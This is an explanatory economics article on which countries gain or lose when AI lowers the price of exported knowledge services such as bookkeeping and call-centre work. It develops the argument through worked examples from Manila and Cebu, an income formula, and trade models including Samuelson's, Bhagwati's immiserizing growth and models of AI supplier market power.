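# Which countries gain and lose when AI makes exported knowledge services cheaper

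## Terms of trade and the trade in knowledge services

Knowledge services include software development, accounting, customer support, design and financial analysis. When sold across a border, they are called tradable cognitive services and count as exports, which many countries use to pay for part of their imports. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do some of this work, which lowers its price. This helps the countries that buy these services and may hurt those that sell them. It is harder to say whether a selling country ends up poorer, because its export prices, export revenue and income can all move in different directions.

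In a hypothetical example, a dental practice in Ohio pays a firm in Manila $12 an hour to keep its books. A month's accounts take ten hours, so the practice pays $120 a month. The firm has 100 such clients, so it sells 1,000 hours a month and takes in $12,000, which covers wages, rent, local taxes and profit.

Then the firm subscribes to an AI system that reads the invoices, matches them to bank statements and drafts the entries. The staff check the drafts and handle unusual cases, which takes five hours instead of ten. The firm pays the AI supplier, usually a foreign company, $5 for each set of accounts. A set now costs $65 to produce. If rival bookkeeping firms have the same software, competition will push the price down to about $65.

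What happens to Manila's income depends on how many more sets of accounts clients buy at $65.

| Per month | Before AI | After AI, same number of clients | After AI, twice the clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of one set of accounts | $120 | $65 | $65 |
| Sets sold | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Hours worked | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Export revenue | $12,000 | $6,500 | $13,000 |
| Paid to the AI supplier | $0 | $500 | $1,000 |
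| Left in the Philippines | $12,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |

Manila needs twice as many clients to earn what it did before. Some of the new clients might be dentists who used to do their own books, and others might leave a bookkeeper in Colombo or Kansas. The income a country gains or loses as its producers win or lose sales to foreign rivals is called the competitiveness effect. How many people switch depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers move from one good to another when relative prices change.

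### Price, revenue and real income

A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports divided by the price of its imports, usually written as an index that starts at 100. If the Philippines exported only these accounts, and the prices of the fuel, wheat and phones it imports did not change, its terms of trade would fall from 100 to 54, since $65 is 54% of $120. Each set of accounts would then buy only about half as many imports as before.

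The income terms of trade are export revenue divided by import prices, so they measure how many imports a country's total export earnings could buy. In the last column of the table, they rise from 100 to 108, with revenue up 8% and the terms of trade down 46%.

Neither number measures real income, which is what a country's income can buy and depends on output as well as the terms of trade. The $1,000 that goes to the AI supplier pays no wages in Manila. The remaining $12,000 is domestic value added, the revenue left for wages, profits and taxes at home after the firm pays for imported inputs, and it buys as much as it did before. In this example, the terms of trade fall sharply and export revenue grows, but real income does not change.

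In the middle column, 500 hours of work disappear, and the country loses whatever those bookkeepers would have earned minus whatever they earn instead. The Philippines is no poorer if they find other work at $12 an hour, but it loses half the income if they find none. A clinic in Cebu may also get its accounts done for less, a gain that export figures don't include.

The Philippines' measured terms of trade fall only if statisticians price the finished job rather than the hour of work. The Manila firm charged $12 an hour before AI and charges the same rate afterwards, so a price index built from hourly rates would show no change, although the Ohio dentist pays barely half as much for the same accounts.

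In telecommunications, revenue has fallen while volume grew. According to the World Trade Organization's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026), international data traffic kept growing in 2024, but new submarine cables and better fibre optics added so much capacity that connection prices fell and the value of trade in telecommunications services declined. That value grew again in 2025, by 7%. Revenue is therefore hard to predict from a falling price alone, even within one industry over two years.

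### How knowledge services cross borders

Manila's bookkeepers work for an outsourcing firm. This is business process outsourcing (BPO), the contracting of routine office work to an outside company, often abroad. Services are also traded in other ways. In *Out of the Factory and into the Back Office*, Baldwin and Grozoubinski (2023) describe freelancers who sell design or transcription directly to foreign clients through internet platforms. They cite an analysis in which a quarter of the people offering services on Freelancer.com, one of the largest platforms, were in India. They expect more to come from business customers, who either buy services from foreign firms or move their own internal processes overseas, as an American bank does when it opens its own accounting centre in Manila. A seller can also set up a subsidiary in the customer's country and serve the customer from there.

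Official trade figures treat these routes differently. They come from the balance of payments, a country's record of transactions between its residents and everyone else, and a firm is resident where it operates, whoever owns it. The outsourcing firm's sale to Ohio is a Philippine export. So is the work that the bank's Manila centre does for its own head office, although the bank sets the price itself. The freelancer's sale should count too, but it may go unreported. When an Indian software company serves Texan clients through an office in Texas, however, those sales are domestic American business. India's services exports include only what the Texas office pays to engineers in India, and the office's profits are recorded as investment income.

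The WTO's *Digitally Delivered Services Trade Dataset* covers only services that cross the border over computer networks, which the General Agreement on Trade in Services classes as "Mode 1", or cross-border supply. It leaves out sales through a local subsidiary, which are Mode 3. Even the Mode 1 figures are partly estimates, which the WTO makes by reallocating balance-of-payments totals and checking them against business surveys. The OECD (2025) points to severe data gaps and to large mismatches when two countries report the same flow. The Indian magazine Down To Earth reports a finding by UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) that poorer countries often cannot split their services trade by mode of supply.

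AI creates another gap in the trade figures. If the Ohio dentist drops the Manila firm and subscribes to a Californian AI service, Philippine exports fall, but the trade figures don't record the replacement because it is a domestic purchase. If the Manila firm buys the subscription instead, the Philippines imports a computer service and still exports bookkeeping.

### The size of the trade

The WTO puts world exports of digitally delivered services at $5.26 trillion in 2025, up 10% in a year. That is 15.2% of world exports of goods and services, and more than half of the $9.56 trillion trade in commercial services. Computer services came to $1.22 trillion, more than double their value in 2019.

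Other totals measure slightly different things. UNCTAD counts digitally *deliverable* services, which could be delivered over a network whether or not they were, so its *International trade* treats the figure as an upper limit on digitally delivered trade. UNCTAD's *Digital economy and technology*, with data to September 2026, puts these services at 56% of world services exports, with almost $4.2 trillion coming from developed economies and $1.3 trillion from developing ones. The share is 15% in the least developed countries. China's commerce ministry puts the same category at $5.6 trillion, according to 第一财经's *全球服务贸易将达20万亿美元，可数字化交付服务增长强劲* (2026), a Chinese business-news report. Xinhua's *Global digital trade hits 7.75 trillion USD with resilience* (2026) gives a much larger total, $7.75 trillion, which also includes $2.49 trillion of trade that customers merely ordered online.

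Only part of this is work that AI might undercut. In the Chinese ministry's breakdown, "other business services", which include accounting and consulting, make up 41.9% of the deliverable total, telecommunications, computer and information services 25.3%, and finance 15.2%. Another 10.8% is charges for the use of intellectual property, such as patent royalties, which don't pay for hours of work that AI could save.

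The trade is still growing fast, but this doesn't fully settle the worry about AI, because the totals are dollar values, which depend on prices, quantities and exchange rates. Ten per cent growth could come with rising prices, or with falling prices and much more work. The WTO cut its 2026 growth forecast for all services from 4.8% to 3.3% because of the effect of war in the Middle East on transport and travel, not because of AI.

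### What AI can do, and what it costs

AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step jobs using tools such as a browser, a spreadsheet or a code editor. As of late 2026, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but their results on office work are more uneven. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But these were a research organisation's tasks, so the results are a poor guide to how well agents match invoices.

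Older evidence already showed gains in routine work. The WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which access to generative AI made call-centre workers 14% more productive on average, and novices and low-skilled workers 34% more. It also notes that automation can reduce the need to outsource some services. Both effects are present in the Manila example, where the software makes the bookkeepers worth hiring for more jobs but also makes it easier for the dentist to manage without them.

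Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of a given level of AI performance is falling about 13-fold a year. They worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, at 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, a five- to ten-fold fall each year.

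These are prices for passing exams. A finished set of accounts also needs retries, checks and a person to sign it off, and Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for market cost. In the Manila example, a 13-fold fall would cut the AI fee from $5 to 38 cents, but the price of a set of accounts only from $65 to about $60.40. Almost all the remaining cost is five hours of human work, so the next big drop in price has to come from AI taking over more of those hours.

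The speed at which an agent's cost falls matters more once the agent can do a whole hour's work but still costs more than the worker. Say an American bookkeeper costs $30 an hour and a Filipino one $12. An agent that starts out costing more than both will undercut the American first. If its cost falls 13-fold a year, it will undercut the Filipino a little over four months later; if it falls fivefold, about seven months later. Low wages protect the seller only for those months, at least for tasks that an agent can do without supervision.

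Many people hoped that digital technology would let poorer countries export low-cost labour directly, as services, without first having to make goods with it. Baldwin and Forslid (2020) argued this in *Globotics and Development*, using a thought experiment which assumed that the cost of trading services would fall a lot while labour's share of the cost of producing them stayed the same. When an AI agent does a bookkeeper's work, labour's share falls, so the second assumption no longer holds.

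### What decides a country's outcome

Whether a country gains or loses when a service becomes cheaper depends largely on whether it is a net exporter of that service, meaning that it sells more of it abroad than it buys from abroad. If the price of bookkeeping falls by $55 per set of books, the buyer saves $55 on each set, and the seller has to absorb the difference by working faster or earning less. The effect can differ by service, since a country may sell bookkeeping and buy cloud computing.

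The outcome also depends on adoption, the use of AI by a country's own firms in production. Adoption is different from building AI models and from exposure, which is the share of a sector's tasks, or of a country's exports, that AI can do or speed up. Suppose Manila's competitors adopt the software and Manila doesn't. The price still falls to $65, but a set takes the Manila firm ten hours, as before, so it now earns $6.50 an hour. The terms of trade are the same as in the table, but the outcome is far worse.

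Trade statistics record what firms sell but not how they produce it, so it is hard to tell how far exporters have adopted AI. To estimate this for the European Union, the WTO combined business surveys with trade data. Its experimental estimate is that firms using AI accounted for 52.4% of the EU's exports of telecommunications, computer and information services in 2024, up from 26.2% in 2022. Large companies made about 90% of the AI-enabled exports in the sectors it studied, so small firms may well be the ones still working more slowly without AI.

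Who keeps the saving depends on competition among bookkeeping firms and among AI suppliers. If bookkeeping firms compete strongly, the saving goes to the dentist. If the Manila firm's rivals are slow to adopt AI, it can go on charging $120 and keep the $55 itself. The AI supplier can also take the saving by raising its fee, if it has the market power. Suppliers do compete, but unevenly. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the effective price of OpenAI's models had fallen 38% since the start of August and Anthropic's 22%, and that Anthropic had charged nearly double OpenAI's price all year. A supplier with no rivals could charge the Manila firm $60 a set. The accounts would still sell for $120, and the Philippines would still record exports of $12,000 a month from the firm's 100 clients, but half of that money would go abroad again.

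## How a lower export price changes a country's income

The bookkeepers in Manila sell everything they produce to foreigners. A country also buys knowledge services, some from its own firms and some from abroad, so when their price falls, it loses on what it sells but saves on what it buys. Its real income also depends on whether its workers have become more productive. A short formula combines these effects.

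### The income formula

Suppose a country's trade balances, so that it spends what it earns. For each sector i, let sᵢ be output, cᵢ residents' spending on the sector's products, and nᵢ = sᵢ − cᵢ net exports, all as shares of GDP. Let the sector's price change by pᵢ per cent and the quantity it produces by qᵢ per cent.

The country's money income grows by Σ sᵢ(pᵢ + qᵢ), where Σ means adding up over all sectors. Its cost of living grows by Σ cᵢpᵢ. Real income grows by the difference between the two:

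Σ sᵢqᵢ + Σ nᵢpᵢ

A sector's output can grow because its workers become more productive or because workers arrive from other sectors. The arrivals add nothing to the national total, at least when the changes are small. If someone produces $12 worth of accounts an hour and could produce $12 worth of something else, a move between the two jobs raises one sector's output by as much as it lowers the other's. That leaves only productivity growth, aᵢ:

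change in real income ≈ Σ sᵢaᵢ + Σ nᵢpᵢ

Each sector therefore contributes its output share times its productivity growth, plus its net export share times the change in its price.

Oulton (2021), in *The effect of changes in the terms of trade on GDP*, uses the same output and spending shares for an economy with two goods. Better terms of trade raise what the country can consume but leave its real GDP unchanged, since GDP measures output. Likewise, a country can lose real income when its export gets cheaper, even if its real GDP doesn't change. GDP does change when imports are inputs and firms charge a markup. Real gross domestic income, which is real GDP plus a "trading gain" from the terms of trade, includes the loss of income, but national accounting manuals differ on which price index to use for it.

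### A worked example

Suppose a country produces knowledge services worth 10% of its GDP, exports services worth 8% and imports services worth 3%. Its net exports are then 5% of GDP, and it uses services worth 5% of GDP itself. If AI lowers the world price by 30% and the country's own firms don't adopt AI, its real income falls by 30% of its net exports, or 1.5% of GDP.

If the country does adopt AI, and its productivity in these services rises by 30%, it gains 3% of GDP (30% of 10%) but still loses 1.5% through the lower price, which leaves it 1.5% better off. That equals its saving on the services it uses itself (30% of 5%). The other 1.5% goes to foreign customers on net. They save 2.4% of the country's GDP on the services they buy from it, while the country saves 0.9% on its own imports.

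A trading partner of the same size exports services worth 3% of its GDP and imports 8%. It produces 5% and uses 10%. As a net importer, it gains 1.5% from the lower price without adopting AI itself.

| Share of GDP | Seller, no adoption | Seller adopts | Buyer, no adoption | Buyer adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from productivity (change in real GDP) | 0 | +3.0% | 0 | +1.5% |
| Effect of the lower price | −1.5% | −1.5% | +1.5% | +1.5% |
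| Change in real income | −1.5% | +1.5% | +1.5% | +3.0% |

The seller doesn't need to match the whole price fall to avoid a loss. Its net exports are half its output, so a 15% rise in productivity would be enough. A country that exported all its output and imported none would need the full 30% just to break even, like the Manila firm. If the productivity comes from a foreign AI system, the country also has to pay for it, and *Burning the Bridge* (2026) points out that such payments reduce the share of export revenue that stays at home.

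The seller's terms of trade worsen whether or not it adopts AI, although a seller that adopts it is still richer than before. Suppose the seller's exports and imports are each 20% of GDP. The cheaper services lower its average export price by 12% and its average import price by 4.5%, so its terms of trade fall by about 7.5%. Multiplying that by the 20% trade share gives 1.5% again.

The buying country's gain may be smaller than in the table, because the price of its own exports may fall. Panagariya (2005), in a briefing paper for a US congressional commission, gave the example of American computer makers that get cheaper technical support from abroad. They can then supply more computers, and if demand hasn't grown, the price foreigners pay for computers falls, so some of the saving goes to foreign buyers.

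Full employment is the assumption that matters most for the exporting country. If a quarter of its knowledge workers lost their jobs and found no other work, it would lose about another 1.75% of GDP at the new price, more than it loses directly from the lower price.

### Why a 30% fall is too big for the formula

The formula is accurate only for small price changes, because it uses the shares from before the price changed. As the price of accounts falls, some bookkeepers move to other jobs and the country exports fewer accounts, so each further fall reduces its income by less. If its net exports shrank steadily from 5% of GDP to zero over the 30% fall, it would lose only 0.75% of GDP. After that, the country would become a net importer and gain from any further fall.

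The formula overstates the adopting seller's gain. A worker who produces 30% more at a price 30% lower earns 9% less, since 1.3 × 0.7 is 0.91. The country's money income falls from 100 to 99.1, and the cost of what it used to consume falls from 100 to 98.5. The country therefore gains 0.6%, well below the formula's 1.5%. For the country to gain 1.5%, productivity would have to rise by 43%, enough to offset the 30% price cut.

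Economists handle this by splitting the large change into small steps and recalculating the shares after each one. Baqaee and Farhi (2024) show in *Networks, Barriers, and Trade* that repeating the first-order calculation this way gives the exact answer. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) use the same method in *AI Meets Trade* to solve a trade model of 76 countries. They split each country's gain into a domestic contribution from its own productivity, a foreign contribution from cheaper imports, and the competitiveness effect. In the worked example, the adopting seller gains 0.6% from its own productivity, 0.9% from cheaper imports and nothing from competitiveness. The seller that doesn't adopt also gains 0.9% from cheaper imports, but it loses 2.4% because it has to sell at its rivals' price.

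### When a trading partner takes over the export

Samuelson (2004), in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, calculated how much a country can lose when a trading partner becomes productive at what the country exports. The United States was the losing country in Samuelson's analysis. Samuelson gave the example of high-school graduates in South Dakota who answered calls about Samuelson's credit card until the bank laid them off and a unit in Bombay took over. Indian call centres now face similar competition from cheaper AI.

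In Samuelson's example, America has 100 workers, each able to make 2 units of good 1 or 0.5 units of good 2. China has 1,000 workers, each able to make 0.05 units of good 1 or 0.2 units of good 2. Everyone spends half their income on each good, and real income is the geometric mean of the quantities consumed (the square root of their product). Without trade, America consumes 100 units of good 1 and 25 of good 2, so its real income is 50, or 0.5 per worker. With trade, each country makes only the good it is relatively better at, producing 200 units, and exchanges half of them for 100 units of the other good. America then consumes 100 units of each good, and its real income doubles to 100, or 1 per worker.

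Then Chinese workers become sixteen times as productive in good 1, America's export. In both countries, making one more unit of good 2 now means giving up four units of good 1, so neither can gain from trade. Trade stops, and American income drops back to 0.5 for as long as the new technology lasts.

The drop goes no further than that, because America's own workers are as productive as before. A country can always make for itself what it made before it traded, so competitors abroad can take away only what it gained from trade. The 0.75% loss in the previous example is everything the country had gained by exporting the service at the old price, and the loss stops growing once exports reach zero.

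Critics found the example too extreme. Bhagwati, Panagariya and Srinivasan wrote *The Muddles over Outsourcing* partly as a reply. Econlib's 2004 blog post *outsourcing mud* summarises their objection that the loss comes from trade disappearing, not from outsourcing. Samuelson half agreed that the example was "too clever by half" and added another with three goods, in which trade grows. America and China each make half the world's supply of the third good, until China doubles its productivity and takes over all of it. American income falls from 52.9 to 42.0, or by about 21%. On the same assumptions, America would earn 33.3 without trade, so it loses a little over half of its gains from trade even though it now imports more.

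This limit applies to a country's average income, so it may be little comfort to call-centre workers, and Samuelson doubted that the winners would ever compensate the losers. It also depends on people being able to return to other work. A Filipino who spent fifteen years in a call centre may earn less than they would have after fifteen years in another trade, and a city's office towers are hard to convert to other uses. A country that built its economy around exporting a service could therefore end up somewhat poorer than if it had never exported it.

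### Growth that makes the grower poorer

In Samuelson's case the harm comes from abroad, but a country's own growth can also lower its income. *Immiserizing Growth* (Bhagwati, 1958) describes a country that becomes able to produce more of its export, and the extra supply lowers the world price so much that the country's real income falls. Bhagwati assumed two countries, two goods, full employment and growth in only one country.

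This outcome is more likely when the country produces little of what it imports, its consumers are slow to give up imports that become more expensive, and its producers are slow to switch to making them. Even together, these conditions are not enough. Either foreign demand must respond so little that foreigners spend less in total on the export when its price falls, or the growth must draw workers and capital out of the industries that compete with imports, or both.

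AI could easily bring about the shift out of import-competing industries. Bhagwati cites Harry Johnson's result that when technology improves evenly in one industry and stays the same in a second, the second industry's output must fall if prices don't change. If AI made Indian programmers much more productive and did little for Indian factories, more Indians would want to be programmers.

The condition on foreign demand is harder to meet when only India expands its output. Suppose India supplied a fifth of the world market for a service, and a 10% price cut raised world purchases by 5% (an elasticity of 0.5). If India produced 10% more, world supply would rise by 2%, the price would fall by about 4%, and Indian revenue would grow by nearly 6%. In this example, Indian revenue would fall only if India supplied more than half of the world market, or an even larger share if other countries' firms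 cut back as the price fell. India also grows most of its own food and makes most of the manufactured goods it uses, which gives it some protection when its export prices fall. A small country that relies on call centres has less of this protection, but it is less likely to move the world price.

But India's competitors would have AI too. If every supplier produced 10% more, the price would have to fall by about 20%, and each supplier's revenue would drop by 12%. By the income formula, any country whose net exports were more than half of its output of the service would then be worse off than before AI. No single country would gain by holding back, since it would face the lower price anyway and have less to sell. A group of exporters could therefore meet Bhagwati's condition together even if none of them met it alone. The harm to India would depend on how much of its trade is in such services.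 Filippucci and colleagues put the five sectors most exposed to AI, which include finance and IT, at nearly 30% of India's exports.

In a numerical example in Samuelson's second appendix, China quadruples its productivity in its export, good 2. If buyers always spend half their income on each good, the price of good 2 falls to a quarter of its original level, and Chinese income doubles from 100 to 200. Samuelson then makes demand less responsive to price, with an elasticity of substitution of one half. The price now falls to a sixteenth, and China's income drops to 64 although its workers produce four times as much. The income formula gives a change of zero here, because China initially exports half of its output and each 1% of extra output lowers the price by 2%. The loss comes later, as exports become a larger share of China's output and the price keeps falling.

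A country with enough power over the world price could restrict its trade to keep growth from making it poorer. *Optimal Policies and Immiserizing Growth* (1969) points out that an optimum tariff would do this. But a country that supplies a fifth of the market would mostly help its competitors by restricting trade.

### Are knowledge services the new commodities?

The older worry about falling export prices concerns raw materials such as coffee, cotton and copper. In 1950 the economists Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer separately argued that countries exporting raw materials would see their terms of trade decline over the long run. One reason was that as people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on food and materials and a larger share on manufactured goods. Another was that factory workers in rich countries had unions and their employers had market power, so they kept the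 gains from higher productivity as higher wages and profits. Plantation workers competed with many others who needed work, so the gains from their higher productivity went to foreign buyers as lower prices.

Economists still disagree about whether commodity prices behaved this way. Oulton calls the terms of trade of the 1950s and 1960s "allegedly declining", and commodity prices rose for years during the boom of the early 2000s. When researchers find a long-run decline, it is usually around 1% a year or less. At that rate a price takes decades to halve, whereas the price of a set of accounts in the Manila example nearly halves at once.

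The argument about demand fits knowledge services badly, because richer people and larger firms don't obviously spend a smaller share of their income on software, finance and design, and trade in these services has so far grown faster than most other trade. The argument about who keeps the gains is much more applicable. Bookkeeping firms in Manila, Colombo and Nairobi can all hire from a large pool of graduates, so they too would pass much of the saving on to foreign buyers. An exporter with a good reputation, or one whose staff know the client's systems, can keep more of it.

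The replacement of Chilean nitrate by synthetic ammonia may be a closer parallel. Chile once earned most of its export income from nitrate, which farmers used as fertiliser. After German chemists learned to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air, Chile lost most of that trade within a generation. Like AI, the substitute came from richer countries and kept getting cheaper. But nitrate miners couldn't make ammonia in the desert, whereas a bookkeeping firm can start using AI within a week. A country that adopts AI therefore loses from the lower price but also gains from its workers' higher productivity, a gain Chile didn't have.

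### How much would demand have to grow?

A lower price can raise export revenue if buyers increase their purchases enough, which requires an elasticity of demand above one. At an elasticity of one, a 30% price cut raises purchases by 43% and leaves revenue unchanged. At an elasticity of two, the same cut roughly doubles purchases and raises revenue by 43%. At an elasticity of one half, purchases rise by 20% and revenue falls by 16%.

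Demand must be slightly more elastic when firms pay a foreign AI supplier. The Manila firm could match its old revenue with 185 clients, but it needs 200 to keep as much money in the Philippines as before, which requires an elasticity of about 1.13.

A country can also gain real income while its export revenue falls, if it uses a lot of the service itself. In the worked example, the seller's net exports are only half of its output. If its service workers stayed in their jobs and sold all they could produce, an elasticity of a little over one half would be enough for the country to gain from its own productivity growth. The elasticity would matter less if workers could move to other jobs at the same pay, because the price would then fall only as far as costs did. In that case, the elasticity would mainly determine how many workers had to move.

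The relevant elasticity depends on who else has cut their price. If only Filipino firms cut theirs, they win customers from firms in India and Kansas, and may gain a lot of work even if total demand for accounts doesn't grow. If all firms cut their prices, new work has to come from people who weren't buying before. New software buyers seem easy to find, since many small businesses would like a custom program but can't afford one. It's less clear that cheaper tax accounts would attract new buyers, because a dental practice needs one set a year at any price.

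Filippucci and colleagues make the same distinction in their model. They assume an elasticity above one when buyers choose between countries selling the same type of service, with lower values for specialised services than for commodities. When firms choose between different types of input, such as accounting and steel, the elasticity is only 0.05 to 0.2. Between bought-in inputs and a firm's own labour and capital, it is 0.6, so a 30% price cut brings 24% more work but 13% less revenue. Households respond more, with an elasticity of one between sectors. These values come from earlier studies of tariff changes and natural experiments, none of which involved a sudden fall in the price of office work. If the values for business customers are right, demand will grow too little to maintain exporters' combined revenue, and each exporter's revenue will depend heavily on how much business it takes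 from the others.

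## Who keeps the saving when a foreign AI system does the work

An exporter that uses a foreign AI system can keep every customer and still lose income, because part of each sale goes to the AI supplier. The bookkeepers in Manila paid the supplier only $5 for each set of accounts. Whether a real supplier would charge $5 or $50 depends mostly on what alternatives its customers have.

### A $100 contract

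Suppose a retailer in Texas pays a firm in Cebu $100 to handle a batch of customer complaints. The firm spends $80 on wages, and the other $20 covers rent, taxes and profit. All $100 stays in the Philippines. Then a new AI agent can do $50 worth of the staff's work, and running it costs its supplier $5. The firm's staff still do the remaining $30 of work.

If several suppliers sell equally good agents, competition pushes the fee down to about $5. If only one supplier has an agent that can do the job, it can charge nearly as much as the staff cost. The firm still saves $5 if the fee is $45.

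| | Before AI | Competing suppliers | One dominant supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer pays | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| AI supplier receives | $0 | $5 | $45 |
| Wages in Cebu | $80 | $30 | $30 |
| Rent, taxes and profit in Cebu | $20 | $65 | $25 |
| Domestic value added | $100 | $95 | $55 |

Export revenue is $100 in every column, but with a dominant supplier the Philippines keeps only $55 of it.

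The $100 price lasts only while the firm's rivals still do the work by hand. Once they buy the same agent, they bid the price down to cost, which is $55 if the agent's suppliers compete and $95 if one supplier dominates. Cebu then keeps $50 in both cases, $30 in wages and $20 for everything else. Who gets the saving now depends on the suppliers' market power. The retailer saves $45 if they compete but only $5 if one dominates, in which case the supplier makes $40.

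It also affects how much new work the lower price brings in. Cebu needs twice as many contracts to earn its original $100. At a price of $55, that requires an elasticity of demand of about 1.2. At $95, it requires an elasticity above 13, which is hardly plausible for any service. A dominant supplier therefore prevents most of the growth in demand that might have replaced the lost work.

### How buyer and supplier split the saving

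Between $5 and $50, the fee depends on bargaining. A simple rule is:

fee = z × (cost of using staff) + (1 − z) × (supplier's own cost)

Here z is the share of the saving that the supplier takes, from 0 to 1. The saving on the Cebu contract is $45, which is $50 of wages minus $5 of running costs. A supplier with a share of one half would charge $27.50. The dominant supplier charges $45, so its share is about 0.89.

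The supplier's share of the saving is different from its profit margin. If the agent cost $1 to run and the supplier charged $3, two-thirds of the fee would be profit. But that $2 profit would be only about 4% of the $49 total saving, and the firm would keep the other $47.

### When adoption makes a country poorer

In *Burning the Bridge*, Eduardo Levy Yeyati builds this rule into a model of a small country with three sectors. Tradables are the goods and services that the country sells at a world price. Local services, such as accounting for domestic clients, are sold only at home. Agents can do some of the tasks in both of these sectors. The third sector is work that needs people, such as personal care. Technology determines which tasks agents can do, and firms give a task to a foreign agent whenever that is cheaper than using local staff.

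As AI agents take over tasks, displaced workers look for other jobs and wages fall, but only to a floor, the lowest pay people will accept. While wages are above the floor, everyone stays employed, and a cheaper way of doing a task raises output. Once wages reach the floor, displacement reduces paid hours instead of wages, and adoption can start to make the country poorer.

The model allows no foreign borrowing, so the country has to pay for foreign agents with exports. In Brazil's accounts, households spend about 36% of their budget on tradables, 35% on local services and 28% on work that only people do. Without agents, $36.40 of tradable output supports $100 of spending. If local service firms pay a tenth of their revenue to foreign agents, each $100 of spending needs another $3.54 of tradables to pay for them, so the same output supports only $91. Tradable output would have to grow by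 almost 10% to keep spending at $100.

At the wage floor, using agents in local services doesn't make exporters any cheaper, so tradable output doesn't grow. Money income therefore always falls, as long as agents cost their suppliers the same as before. Value added at constant prices, which is roughly real GDP, may still rise, because residents buy more accounts when accounts are cheaper. On Brazil's figures, it rises only if agents cost less than about 15% as much as staff. When exporters use the agents, less than about 66% is enough.

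These percentages are also limits on the supplier's share of the saving. A supplier that takes 30% of the saving charges at least 30% of what staff cost, even if its own costs are almost nothing. So if suppliers take more than about 15%, further adoption in Brazil's local services lowers value added, however little the agents cost to run. The threshold for tradables is 66%. Below these thresholds, the result depends on what the agents cost to run.

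The agent in the Cebu contract replaces $50 of staff time. If Brazil's figures applied there, adoption would raise value added only at fees below about $33 if the firm exported, or about $7 if it served local clients. A $5 fee would be low enough in either case, a $45 fee would be too high in both, and a $20 fee would be low enough only if the firm exported.

Exporters have the higher threshold because they can sell more at the world price when their costs fall, and the extra sales earn the foreign currency that pays for the agents. In the Brazilian version of the model, each 1% cut in exporters' cost of getting tasks done raises their output by about 1.4%. By contrast, a local accountant sells to Brazilians, who have less to spend as more money goes abroad.

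Mexico's thresholds are 0.17 in local services and 0.45 in tradables. Profits and other non-wage income take a larger share of tradable revenue there, so output in the model responds less to lower costs. That share may be a poor guide to how much Mexican exporters could expand. When Levy Yeyati replaces it with estimates from American manufacturing, Mexico gains in many more scenarios. The model's formula would then put the tradable threshold between about 0.68 and 0.79.

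Of the model's assumptions, a fixed world price fits knowledge services least well, because exporters in many countries are adopting the same agents. In the model, if the price of Brazil's tradables fell by 1% while wages were at the floor, money income would fall by about 2.4% and real consumption by about 1.3%. The whole loss in consumption comes from lost paid work. The income formula from the previous section would show no loss, because it assumes full employment and Brazil starts with no net exports of tradables in the model.

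The accounts are from 2014, before generative AI. The model takes from them only how households divide their spending and how firms' revenue divides between wages and other income. The supplier's share is not observed, so the model covers values from 0 to 0.98. Under the model's assumptions, losses become certain at 0.15, but nobody knows whether Brazil is above or below it. With other ways of classifying industries and measuring wages, the local-service threshold ranges from 0.14 to 0.30 across Brazil and Mexico. The wage floor matters more, because if wages start well above it, some versions of the model show no fall in consumption at any supplier share tested.

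### Lost skills and the next contract

A supplier can charge no more than staff would cost, as long as the firm could go back to using them. But people learn the work by doing it, so if AI agents handle the complaints for several years, experienced staff leave and no one trains replacements. Doing the work by hand then becomes slower and more expensive, which lets the supplier charge more.

Suppose that when the Cebu contract comes up for renewal, staff wages for the work AI now does would be $60 instead of $50. A supplier that still takes 0.89 of the saving can raise its fee from $45 to about $54, although its own costs haven't changed. Handling the complaints then costs the firm $104, more than before it adopted AI, but the firm pays because going back to staff would cost $110.

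Firms might expect higher fees and still adopt the AI system. Each firm is too small to affect how many trained people the country has, so keeping its own staff would raise its costs now and do almost nothing to lower its fee later. The damage may also be hard to see in the national accounts. In the model, local service firms respond to a higher fee by buying less agent work, so the total bill stays the same but the country gets less work for it.

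A supplier can raise its fee this way only if local staff are the customer's best alternative. If another supplier offers the same work for $12, including the cost of switching, the fee can't go above $12, even if local skills have declined. *Burning the Bridge* includes this limit, so evidence that a country has lost skills isn't enough to show that suppliers can raise their fees.

### Losses without a wage floor

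A country can also lose even when everyone stays employed. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that imports AI from a supplier with market power. Workers displaced by AI crowd into another sector, where their pay falls. If AI is cheap, the country as a whole usually gains, but the displaced workers often lose.

A slightly higher fee for a foreign AI system doesn't help the workers it replaced, because a firm that adopts the system no longer needs them at all and won't switch back. Raising the price of other machines normally does help, because some firms go back to hiring workers. The higher AI fee makes the firm's products more expensive, so the displaced workers may lose again, which has been called a "double harm". More of the country's income also goes abroad.

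The supplier can charge a fee for each use and a fixed fee for access. A firm with 10 clients pays the same access fee as one with 1,000, so the fee keeps small firms out of the market and leaves buyers with less choice. If a government caps one fee, the supplier can raise the other.

In this model, falling pay also limits the supplier's fee, which works against the effect of lost skills. When many firms adopt AI, the people they lay off will work for less. If pay in Cebu fell by a fifth, staff could do the $50 of work for $40, and a supplier charging $45 would lose the contract. Because pay can fall within months while skills take years to fade, a supplier may have the least power over its customers soon after they adopt AI and gain more later.

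Athey and Scott Morton's main model has no exports, so it can't show what happens when AI lowers the price of a country's exports. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) study a developing country that exports only labour. Rich countries combine this labour with capital, and a new technology lets capital do some of labour's tasks.

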